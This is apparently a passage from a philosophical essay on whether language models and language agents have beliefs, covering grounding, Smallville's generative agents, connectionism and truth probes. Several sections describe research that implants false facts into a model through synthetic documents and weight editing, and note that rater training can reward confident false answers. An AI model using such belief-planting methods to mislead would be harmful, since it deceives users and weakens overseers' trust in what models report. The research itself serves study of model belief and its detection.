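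The reply shows that the state is connected to cats, but the state is also connected to the word "cat", to the people who write about cats and to their mistakes. As with the frog, someone has to explain which of these the state is about.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the sceptical view with an imaginary octopus. Two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in until it can imitate one of them, though it has never seen anything on land. Then one of the people invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would not understand the description. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about this, but point out that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what causes the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

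In one experiment, small transformers learned from sequences that a hidden process had generated. The networks' activity came to encode how probable each state of the process was, although they were trained only on its output. This shows that learning from text alone doesn't rule out learning about the source of the text, but language has a far more complicated source than the process in the experiment.

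Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has found what produces its data, either. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. The network had apparently learned to predict where planets go without learning the general law governing their motion.

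Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge negative results of this kind, and admit that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of their conditions to some degree. Their case is strongest if representation also comes in degrees. It gives weaker support to the claim that a particular state has a particular content, because a state could satisfy conditions from all five theories even if the theories disagreed about what it represents. They think a system that represents the world has beliefs and desires only if it also has stable dispositions to act.

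### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a language model's states could be about the world. They call this the vector grounding problem because these models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, rather than symbols. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding". In four of them, a word is linked to perception and movement, to other words, to a body of knowledge, or to the shared practices of a group of speakers. They think the central issue is the fifth, referential grounding, which is the connection between a state and the thing in the world that it is about.

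In their view, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection. A model trained to match pictures with captions has more kinds of input than one trained only on text, but its training may have rewarded only good matches. A text-only model could have grounded states if it had the right causal and historical relations to the world.

They think that some language models do have these relations, particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Before this stage, the model has learned only to continue text. If a web page says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good prediction repeats the mistake. Human raters who know better will prefer "Canberra" because of a fact about Australia. Training can then strengthen states that track this fact, not just states that track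 what people tend to write.

This is a promising answer to the objection that nothing in the training is about the world. But ordinary text prediction may already help tie a model's states to the world, since most of what people write about capitals is true and a model that tracks the facts will often predict better. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything or know what they mean, and they think grounded states are probably not enough for either.

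Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that only referential grounding connects a state directly to things in the world, but says the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

Human raters reward answers that seem true to them. These answers are usually true, just as most small dark moving things near a pond are flies, but when a confident false answer satisfies a rater, training strengthens whatever produced it. So the history of training may fit "this is true" and "a rater would accept this" equally well. Nobody arranged the frog's evolution to separate flies from other small dark moving things, but a developer could separate truth from rater approval by choosing questions on which raters are often wrong and rewarding the answers that later turn out to be correct.

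## AI agents that store their beliefs as English sentences

Researchers need probes, edits and a good deal of argument to work out what a network's inner states are about. Some AI systems also keep notes in plain English, which anyone can read. One such system is a language agent, a program that adds a text memory, planning steps and means of acting to a language model. If the memory contains the sentence "There is a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe", it may seem to be the agent's belief box.

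### One entry in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated village called Smallville, whose 25 characters all ran on the same language model, a version of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each character, and the program split it into separate memories. Whenever a character did or saw something, the program added a sentence to that character's memory, such as "The refrigerator is empty."

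The list soon became too long for the model to read all at once, so the program chose entries by adding three numbers:

> score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales an entry's recency, importance and relevance to run from 0 to 1, then adds them. Recency falls by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry. The model rates the event's importance from 1 to 10, and it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how similar the entry is to the current situation.

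Suppose that Isabella, who works at the cafe, sees her friend Maria come in. With invented numbers, three of Isabella's entries might score as follows:

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

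The party entry comes first, although the program has used the others more recently. Its full cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers give Isabella the intention to hold a party at the cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14th.
2. When Maria comes in, the program retrieves the entry about the party.
3. It sends the model a description of Isabella, the time, what she has just seen and a summary of the relevant memories. It then prompts the model for her reaction.
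4. The model produces an invitation, which the program stores in Maria's memory.
5. When the model later plans Maria's day, the program can retrieve the invitation, and the plan can include the party.
6. On the day, the model chooses a location for the planned action, and the program moves Maria's figure to the cafe.

Maria came to the party and brought Klaus, because her description included a crush on him. Twelve characters besides Isabella heard about the party, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three mentioned other commitments, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

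Two or three times a day, the model also drew general conclusions from a character's recent entries, for example that Klaus was dedicated to his research. The program stored these conclusions as new entries, with a note of the evidence for each.

Park and colleagues say it is only shorthand to write that Isabella "invites" Maria. They compare their characters to animated Disney characters and say that the behaviour does not imply genuine agency. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the design for teaching, in a course exercise where every prompt includes a short account of the character's traits, so that account never has to be retrieved.

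### Notes about a real user

OpenClaw, a current program for running a personal AI agent, has a similar memory, and according to its documentation, part of the design comes from the Smallville research. If a user types "Remember that I prefer TypeScript" (a programming language), the agent writes a note to a text file. The program loads its main memory files at the start of each session, so the next time the user wants code, the model can read the note and should choose TypeScript. The agent can search older notes by meaning or by keyword. A background process called dreaming moves some of the notes that the agent retrieves often into a long-term file.

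The documentation's claim that "there is no hidden state" fairly describes what the model remembers from one session to the next. But the network learned what TypeScript is during training, so nobody had to write that in a file.

### The argument that these agents think in English

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents have beliefs and desires, as part of a larger argument that things can go well or badly for them. They say the best candidate for an agent's belief that *p* is a sentence in its memory that means that *p*. They argue that such sentences meet Fodor's three conditions for supporting common-sense psychology. "The refrigerator is empty" can be true or false, the entry about the party affects what the agent Isabella does, and the generalizations of common sense mostly hold, since we can predict much of her behaviour from what she believes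 and wants.

They conclude that language agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis and that "their language of thought is English!"

Other theories also support attributing beliefs to these agents. Some philosophers think that to have a belief is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if the belief were true. Others, such as Dennett, think a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well. On both views, Isabella's preparations are evidence that she has beliefs, whatever is happening inside the program. David Lewis identified beliefs as whatever states play the roles that folk psychology describes, and the designers of these agents built the memory to play such roles.

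Two views are less favourable to the idea that these agents have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks believing partly involves being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness could at most be a borderline believer. On the other view, only a scientific theory of human thinking can specify what role a belief plays, so an agent may be too unlike us to have beliefs.

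The evidence from the party is weaker than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest. They say that the agent invited every resident of Smallville, but only half of the others had heard about the party. Four characters were interested but never planned to go, which doesn't fit common-sense generalizations well. But people do forget parties, and Fodor required only that most of the generalizations hold.

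### Does the entry do the work, or the model?

Stich suggested testing whether an inner sentence matters by covering it up. Park and colleagues ran a very similar test. A character called Abigail denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv when she had no access to her memories, but described him as enthusiastic about poetry and art when she did. They also asked 100 people to rank how believable the answers from several versions of the agents were, and the answers ranked lower as the researchers removed conclusions, plans and observations. This shows that the memory entries affected what the agents said, but not that the agents believed anything.

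But a shopping list also affects what a shopper does, and nobody thinks the list contains the shopper's beliefs. The agent's program sorts the stored sentences and pastes them into prompts, but the step from "There is a party at five" to "Walk to the cafe" happens inside the neural network, which turns the English into lists of numbers before doing anything else with it.

Stich's imaginary inference device also read sentences from a screen, and Fodor allowed rules of inference to be built into the way a system runs. So the entries can't be ruled out as beliefs just because a network processes them. How much the network adds to them is more important. The simple inference machine would draw the same inferences if we replaced `blick` with another unused string throughout its memory. If we replaced "party" with "blick" throughout Smallville, the model might infer from context that a blick was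 some kind of gathering, but it would otherwise have nothing to connect a blick with decorating the cafe. A good part of what "party" contributes comes from what the network learned in training.

The network also helps separate beliefs from desires, which is part of the belief box's job. An agent's memory keeps both in one list, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify a desire by its wording, "You desire that …". Taken literally, a sentence with that wording in the belief box would be a belief about what the agent desires. It works as a desire only because the model plans accordingly when it reads the sentence. Some of OpenClaw's notes about its user are instructions, such as "Use TypeScript", which are neither true nor false.

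Another problem is that the Smallville prompts have the language model work out how a character would respond, much as a novelist might. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a novelist who works out what each of her characters would do from that character's beliefs and desires. To avoid saying that her characters really have beliefs, they propose that a system has none if the explanation of its behaviour involves someone else's mental states about that behaviour. A puppet, for example, has no beliefs, because the puppeteer decides what it does.

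If the language model has mental states about what Isabella would do, it seems to be her puppeteer, and she has no beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the model is part of Isabella, since they compare it to her cerebral cortex, and a person's cortex isn't a separate agent controlling them. But the same model also runs the other 24 characters, which makes it look more like one actor playing every part. The problem is less serious for an agent that works for a real user under its own name, because there is no separate character for the model to play.

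### What Mrs. T's case suggests

A text file containing only "McKinley was assassinated" is a much worse candidate for a believer than Mrs. T, who could at least answer questions and draw some conclusions. But a language agent with the same sentence in its memory can answer that McKinley is dead, that somebody killed him and that he can't have given a speech the following week. Its model contains information about death and murder, which supplies the related beliefs that Mrs. T had lost.

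The language model can also supply mistaken assumptions, which need not appear anywhere in the characters' memories. When asked about her neighbour Adam Smith, a character called Yuriko said he was an economist who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*. Other characters walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dorm, apparently because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people. Park and colleagues suggest describing the bathroom as a "one-person bathroom".

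This creates a dilemma for the claim that the agents think in English. If we count the knowledge stored in the network among an agent's beliefs, most of those beliefs are not stored as English sentences. If we don't count it, the only context for each entry in the file is the other entries, and the agent looks more like Mrs. T. Fodor could escape the dilemma, because he held that content does not depend on a thinker's other beliefs. But he would still have to explain what connects the agent's words with things in the world.

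An entry can also be in the file without having any effect. When someone asked Tom about Isabella's party, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to talk to her there about the election, if the party was happening. The program had retrieved the entry about their planned conversation and missed the one in which he heard about the party. We might say that Tom believed there was a party and had momentarily forgotten it, as people forget names. But if the program never retrieved the entry again, it would be odd to say that he still believed it.

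### Do a language model's words mean anything?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the sentences a language model produces have no literal meaning. They claim that words have literal meaning only if the person using them has certain intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have none of the right kind. If they are right, these sentences fail the first of Fodor's conditions, which looked like the easiest to meet because English sentences have meanings.

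Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still say that her statement is false, because she meant the animal. They argue that the meaning of even unambiguous words depends on the speaker's attitudes, because a string of letters could mean anything and a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. The speaker doesn't have to do this consciously. Sita implicitly intends to say that there is an animal in the window if that thought explains why she says what she does.

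They give several reasons to think that a model has no such intentions. It processes text as numbered fragments, often not whole words, and learns to predict the next one. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein structures, and they see no way for it to represent the difference between these and language. They also say that "bat" has the same numerical code whether it means the animal or the sports equipment.

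That last point is true only at the start of the process. Each layer of the network adjusts the numbers for a word based on the words before it, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in "The cricketer picked up his bat" and "Out of the cave flew a bat". This doesn't settle whether either set of numbers amounts to a thought about bats. But if it does, and if it explains the output, the model has an implicit intention by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard. Their argument therefore depends on whether a network's inner states can be about things in the world, which is at least as hard to settle for bats as it was for squares on an Othello board.

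### Borrowing meaning from a community

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can refer to things because of how other people have used those words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the argument with a student called Lucy, who has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he, rather than Gödel, proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, because she got his name from people who use it for him. A language model also learns names from people who use them, so on this argument it can refer to Peano too, much as Burge's patient could talk about arthritis without knowing exactly what it was.

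Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer using it for the emperor. Kripke concluded that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. The example shows that a new intention can break the name's connection to the emperor, but it shows less clearly that keeping the connection requires an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that it might require a very slight intention to belong to the linguistic community, and see no clear argument that a model can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention wouldn't settle which kind of bat a speaker meant.

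Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2021 that we shouldn't expect meaning in a machine to work exactly as it does in people. They propose that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information connected with that word in training, without any need for intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model might then always refer to a famous boxer when it used the name "Muhammad", even when it was telling some other Muhammad his credit score.

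Yuriko's answer about her neighbour closely resembles this imaginary case. On Cappelen and Dever's principle, her words "Adam Smith" would refer to the eighteenth-century economist, and it would be true that he wrote *The Wealth of Nations*. It is more natural to say that she made a false statement about her neighbour. A defender of the proposal could count the agent's stored memories among the causal sources, since they connect the name with the neighbour.

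A photocopy of a book has a meaning even though a photocopier has no intentions, and Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that a model's output gets its meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning but say that this depends on preserving the original text. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on the same strings of words would produce the same output in either language, so they conclude that its output is not sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier's output is not sensitive to meaning in this sense either, since it would make the same marks whatever language the book was in.

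Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view has the odd consequence for language agents that Isabella's first entry about the party has a meaning, because human researchers wrote it, but her invitation to Maria has none, because the model wrote it. The program stores and retrieves both in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that readers only pretend that the invitation means something, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to form an English sentence. But the pretence, if it is one, helps us predict what Maria does as well as understand the text. Reading her memory gives us a reason to look for her at the cafe at five o'clock, whereas reading the ant's trail wouldn't help us predict what the ant will do next.

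### Meaning something without believing it

Even if a model's words have their ordinary meanings, the model may not believe the sentences it produces. Suppose Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and she has no idea which kind of bat is meant. If she repeats the sentence, her words can still have a definite meaning, taken from the person she heard, although she has no definite belief about an animal or a cricket bat. Similarly, a library contains many meaningful sentences, some of which contradict others, but it has no beliefs. So Mandelkern and Linzen could be right about reference even if no language agent has ever had a belief.

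If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's outputs are meaningless, an agent can't have beliefs simply by storing those outputs, which undermines the claim that it thinks in English. It might still have beliefs without meaningful words, as many people think dogs do. Arguments based on the agent's behavior are less affected, because they don't depend on its sentences meaning anything.

To find out whether an agent believes its notes, we need to know what it does with them. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the notes and instructions that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, reads at the start of a session. If two instructions contradict each other, the agent may follow either one arbitrarily. The model treats the text files only as context, so users who want to block an action completely have to use separate settings. Suppose an agent has a note that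 the backups are the only copy of a user's files. The note has the same meaning whether or not the agent reads it. But if the agent reads it and still deletes the backups while trying to keep the files safe, we have good reason to doubt that the agent believes it.

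## Adding one belief to a neural network

Deleting one line from an agent's text file leaves the other lines unchanged. People seem to lose beliefs in much the same way. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave the example of Henry, who may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They used the example to illustrate folk psychology's assumption that a person can lose one belief and keep the rest. They then argued that some neural networks contain nothing that fits this assumption, and that if human minds work like those networks, there are no beliefs.

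They called the assumption propositional modularity. On this assumption, beliefs are functionally discrete, they have content, and each can play its own part in causing other beliefs and behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that one belief can be active while another is idle. A belief can be discrete in this sense and still depend on other beliefs. For example, someone who had never heard of cars or refrigerators couldn't believe what Henry believed about his keys.

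The example of Inspector Clouseau illustrates the part about causes. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to this conclusion. According to folk psychology, there is normally a fact about which one did, or whether both did, even if he has held both for years.

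### Sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to judge ten true sentences and six false ones. They coded each sentence as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for what the sentence says about it. Here are four of the sentences, and one that they used only for a second network:

| Sentence | Code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | true |
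| Cats have fur | 11001100 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 00110000 | true |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 00111100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 11001000 | true |

Network A had 16 input units, one for each digit, four hidden units and one output unit. A training procedure called backpropagation repeatedly adjusted the weights on the connections between units to reduce the network's errors. Ramsey and colleagues stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified some new sentences correctly, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

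It is hard to locate the belief that dogs have fur in Network A. All three animals' codes begin with 11, so the weights from the first two input units affect the answer to every sentence, and the other weights also affect the answers to many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' paws played a part when it accepted "Dogs have fur".

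They trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Older models of memory gave each proposition its own labelled node, so the added belief would have been easy to locate. Network B's weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable group of these differences was the belief that fish have eggs. Training on a few more sentences would produce yet another network. All these networks would store the information that dogs have fur, but a description of their weights and units alone would reveal nothing else they had in common. Folk psychology, by contrast, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as belonging to one psychological kind.

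The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks. Network B was trained separately, so unless both networks started from the same weights, many of the differences would have appeared even without the extra sentence. A better test would be to add one fact to a network that is already trained.

*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from neural networks to eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues restricted it to networks that spread their information widely, have hidden units that don't stand for anything in particular, and are meant as theories of thinking, not just of the brain's hardware. They took no position on whether human minds are like this. They accepted that a badly mistaken theory can be about real things, as Ptolemy's astronomy was about real planets. But nobody now believes in caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century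 chemists identified with heat, because nothing in the later theory resembles it. They thought that if human minds are networks of this kind, beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, but admitted that this was a judgement call.

Stich soon gave up this last step in *Do True Believers Exist?*, because he came to think that there may be no answer to whether the terms of a badly mistaken theory refer to anything. Even if he is right about that, Network A would still lack discrete beliefs.

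### Other places to look for the belief

Ramsey and colleagues objected to the suggestion that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units, because beliefs last longer than these patterns do. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and every other sentence has its own pattern. The network has a pattern only while it is processing the sentence, and it can have only one pattern at a time. But you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you weren't thinking about it a minute ago.

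The belief could instead be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, as sugar is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry. But because all of Clouseau's dispositions would come from the same weights, Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that the one concerning the train was active while the one concerning the hotel was inactive.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking what would have happened without it. If a witness hadn't believed there had been a crash, she wouldn't have called for help. If she hadn't believed that cats have fur, she would still have called. By this test, the first belief caused the call and the second didn't, however her brain stores them. Stich answered that Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the train but, without it, would have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would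 then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in his reasoning.

Stich is right about the test, but the problem is not limited to beliefs. If two children throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the window would have broken without that stone too. We can still say which stone broke it, because we can trace each one's path. The dispute about networks is whether each belief has a separate causal path to trace.

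Others thought that beliefs could belong to a higher level of description. Smolensky held in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that the numbers in these networks correspond to features finer than the concepts we consciously use. The psychologist Gregory Stone quotes him as saying that successful lower-level theories usually enrich higher-level ones rather than replace them. Smolensky compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics. On this view, a description in terms of symbols could be a good approximation, as Newton's laws are for planets.

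In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich replied that classical mechanics is false, whatever its virtues, and that mental symbols are more like caloric than like planets. Suppose a network answers yes when asked whether the hippie touched the debutante, and we retrain it to answer no. A symbolic model would only have to add "not" to one stored sentence, but the retraining changes weights throughout the network. Stich was criticising psychologists' symbolic theories here, and put off discussing folk psychology. The example threatens folk psychology less if folk psychology doesn't require stored sentences.

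Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, argued that describing beliefs in sentences doesn't commit us to sentences in the head. We describe cooking and protein folding in sentences without supposing that there are sentences in the saucepan or the protein. When we say that someone believes something, we are commenting on a wide range of things she can do and say, and the whole person has the belief. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, made a related criticism of propositional modularity. If it requires only that some mechanism makes our talk of beliefs true, networks are no threat to it. If it requires the mechanism to have a separate part for each belief, networks may be a threat, but that requirement was never part of common sense.

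Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, objected that philosophers, including himself, had been announcing what ordinary people assume about belief without doing any research. Clark had also claimed that folk psychology requires a believer to be able to judge that she once misapplied a concept. Stich was fairly sure that his cat couldn't do this, but several members of his family would have insisted that it had beliefs. The lack of research counts against Stich's own argument at least as much as against Clark's, because Stich's argument requires ordinary people to be committed to propositional modularity.

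### Changing one answer out of two

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if networks store propositions separately in some way that is hard to see. A much smaller network than theirs shows how this is possible. It has two inputs, each with its own weight. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get its answer.

| Question | Inputs | Answer with weights 3 and 1 | Answer with weights 4 and 2 |
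|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 1, −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1, 0 | 3 | 4 |

Both weights help to produce the first two answers, so the network doesn't store the first answer in either weight alone. But if we raise each weight by 1, the first answer changes and the second stays the same. The change adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the first answer and 1 − 1 = 0 to the second, so it plays no part when the network answers the second question.

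So Ramsey and colleagues need a further argument to get from "every weight helps with every answer" to "nothing in the network is a separate belief". In an abstract on PhilArchive, Daniel Haybron says that any problem comes from storing many items in the same weights, not from spreading each item over many weights. The example shows that we can sometimes separate items even when they share weights. It works because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), drawn as arrows, are at right angles. In a network with two weights, no third input can be at right angles to both, which is why the answer to the third question changes as well. Network A also has hidden units, so we shouldn't expect to separate its contents so neatly.

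Direct weight editing applies the same idea to language models. Suppose we want a model to name Rome as the capital of France. The editing method treats part of the network as a store that links keys to values. The key is the network's activity when it reaches the end of the subject, "France", and the value is activity that leads it to output "Paris". The method calculates a change to the weights so that the same key leads to a value for "Rome". One recent method, AlphaEdit, also constrains the change so that, as far as possible, the keys for other facts still lead to their old values.

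### Cakes at 450 degrees

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model really believes a fact that researchers have added in this way. They used 24 false claims, usually adding one at a time to Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Others ranged from plausible news about golf to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting reasons and consequences.

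Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with two other methods. One was to put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of twenty versions. The other was to train the model on 40,000 documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, that another language model had written as if the claim were true. They trained Llama to predict the text of these documents, much as it had originally learned from ordinary text. They also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to make the model less likely to bring up the claim everywhere.

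First they checked whether the model applied the false claim to related questions. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate how much a bakery spends maintaining its equipment. With the instructions or the documents, the model usually answered in line with the false claim, except when the claim was absurd. Direct editing mostly failed this test. The documents about gravity even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

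Slocum and colleagues then told the model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The model that had learned from documents usually kept to the claim and often argued back, although it was less steady on the most absurd claims. The model that had only been given instructions often gave in. In a further experiment on six of the claims, they made a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 word fragments made almost no difference.

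Finally, the researchers examined the model's internal activity with probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. After the model was given the instructions or trained on the documents, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, the researchers added 20 false and 20 true facts to a smaller model and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. These probes detected most of the false facts, but among those learned from documents, they missed every claim about events too recent for the model's original training data and three of the five claims about slightly earlier events.

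Even when a probe could distinguish an added fact from a genuine one, the model may still have believed the added fact. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes detected this difference. Similarly, a person may remember which of her beliefs came from an oddly written book and still hold all of them.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the speed of instructions with the effects of training. It describes training a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with each fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to rely on facts placed there. This worked better than giving the same facts to the original model. But when someone kept pushing back in conversation, the model gave in more easily than 25 comparison models, each of which had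 learned a single fact from 10,000 documents.

### Facts that stay isolated

Suppose that after a direct edit, a model gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes but still writes 350 into the code for the oven. The model is a little like Stich's Paul, who acquired one sentence of a future science and none of the theory around it. But it is a worse candidate for a believer than Paul, because his sentence would interact with that theory if he had it. The model already has plenty of information about ovens and bakeries, and the new fact fails to affect it.

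This doesn't show that language models have no discrete beliefs, since the result may be due to the editing method. The method needs a short subject and a short answer, such as "France" and "Rome". Slocum and colleagues had to break their detailed stories into statements of that form, such as the claim that a 2022 abortion amendment in Kansas passed by 52% to 48%. If they shortened the subject to "the amendment", the model couldn't connect it with the rest of the story. If they kept all the detail, the method attached the answer to the whole phrase rather than to the amendment itself. Applying the edit to many rewordings of each statement didn't reliably help.

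Such an edit should also change every answer that depends on the new fact and leave unrelated answers alone, but the weights aren't labelled to show which answers are which. In the network with two weights, we kept the second answer fixed because we had decided it was unrelated to the first. If it had followed from the first, keeping it fixed would have been a mistake. Removing just one of Henry's beliefs is likewise easier to describe than to do, because he should also stop expecting to find keys when he opens the refrigerator.

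### What a successful addition shows

Training on documents comes closer to adding one belief. Slocum and colleagues left the model's original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a separate set of numbers added to those weights. Removing the adapter restores the old model. The simplest kind of adapter has one number for each row and one for each column of every grid of weights it changes. It changes each weight by the product of its row's number and its column's number. They found that even this adapter worked well after ten passes through the documents, though after one pass it did much worse than a larger adapter.

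An adapter of this kind changes weights throughout the grid, as Ramsey and colleagues would have expected, but it is still a definite addition that someone can put in or take out. This weakens their claim that nothing in such a network could be the added belief. However, the adapter adds more than one belief. It adds the whole story about baking at 450°F, including the reasons and the consequences, and it can also add a habit of bringing the subject up. One model trained on false claims about a drug for motor neurone disease mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. The ordinary web pages made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

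Clouseau's problem also remains. If the model sets an oven to 450°F, we can remove the adapter and see whether it goes back to 350°F. If it does, something in the story caused the change, but we won't know whether it was the claim that 450°F is standard or the claim that it gives a better crust. Either might have been enough without the other, so removing them one at a time could mislead us in the way Stich described. Being able to add and remove a group of beliefs is therefore weaker evidence for propositional modularity than it first appears.

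These experiments also bear on holism, because the variety of the documents mattered a great deal. When Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of 40,000 varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse when it had to use the fact elsewhere. So a model can have the right answer in thousands of wordings and still lack most of the connections that would make it useful. A holist would say that a model trained on paraphrases doesn't fully have our belief about cakes. Fodor could answer that it has the belief but fails to draw conclusions from it, as people often do. Both would predict the same code for the oven, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them is right.

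The addition is also gradual. The model typically began to favour a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the more absurd claims needed more. In his 1994 article, Stich asked when in training a network starts to represent something, and whether it represents it better as training goes on. He noted that representation in the language of thought doesn't come in degrees, since a sentence is either in the belief box or not. It would be arbitrary to say that any one of the documents put the sentence there.

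Absurd claims were harder to add because of what the model had already learned. On most of the tests, the probability that the original model gave to a false claim accounted for around 60 per cent of the variation in how well the claim took hold. This is a kind of holism about evidence, not content. Fodor rejected holism about content but insisted that how far we accept a claim depends on everything else we accept. If the model's information about planets and falling objects makes an inverse cube law harder to add, this may even be a reason to think that the model understood the law in roughly our sense.

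After training on that law, the model used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues gave it a text that stated the law and asked it to find the mistake, it could correctly identify the law. Propositional modularity doesn't rule this out, since a person can also have a belief and fail to use it. But a person who calculated with a law and then called it false would normally be pretending or have changed her mind. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that false claims were true, and it did well on simple questions but badly when asked to examine its reasoning. Models trained on documents generally held up better, so pretence doesn't seem to fully explain the physics case either. On Stich's account of belief reports, we could say that the model believes the law when we want to predict its calculations, and that it doesn't when we want to know what it will accept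 in a textbook.

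## Looking for truth judgements inside language models

A model may calculate with a false law and then reject the same law in a textbook. Researchers have tried to look inside models for what they really think, using small classifiers called truth probes, which are like the ones that recovered the Othello board. A truth probe looks for a difference between a model's internal activity for true sentences and for false ones.

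### How a truth probe works

Building a truth probe takes four steps:

1. Collect sentences and label each one, for example "Tripoli is a city in Libya" as true and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" as false.
2. Give each sentence to the language model and record the activity in one layer at the sentence's last word. Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the activity at the first word can't reflect what the rest of the sentence says.
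3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the recorded numbers. The classifier never receives the sentences themselves.
4. Test it on a new topic. If a probe trained on cities and companies also works on animals, it has probably found something more general than a fact about cities.

The simplest probes are linear, which means that they only take a weighted sum of the numbers. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) uses probes of this form:

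> p(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the recorded numbers and the w's are the weights. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and we can read anything above 0.5 as "true". Real models have thousands of x's, but suppose that an invented model has only two, and that training has given them the weights 1 and −1:

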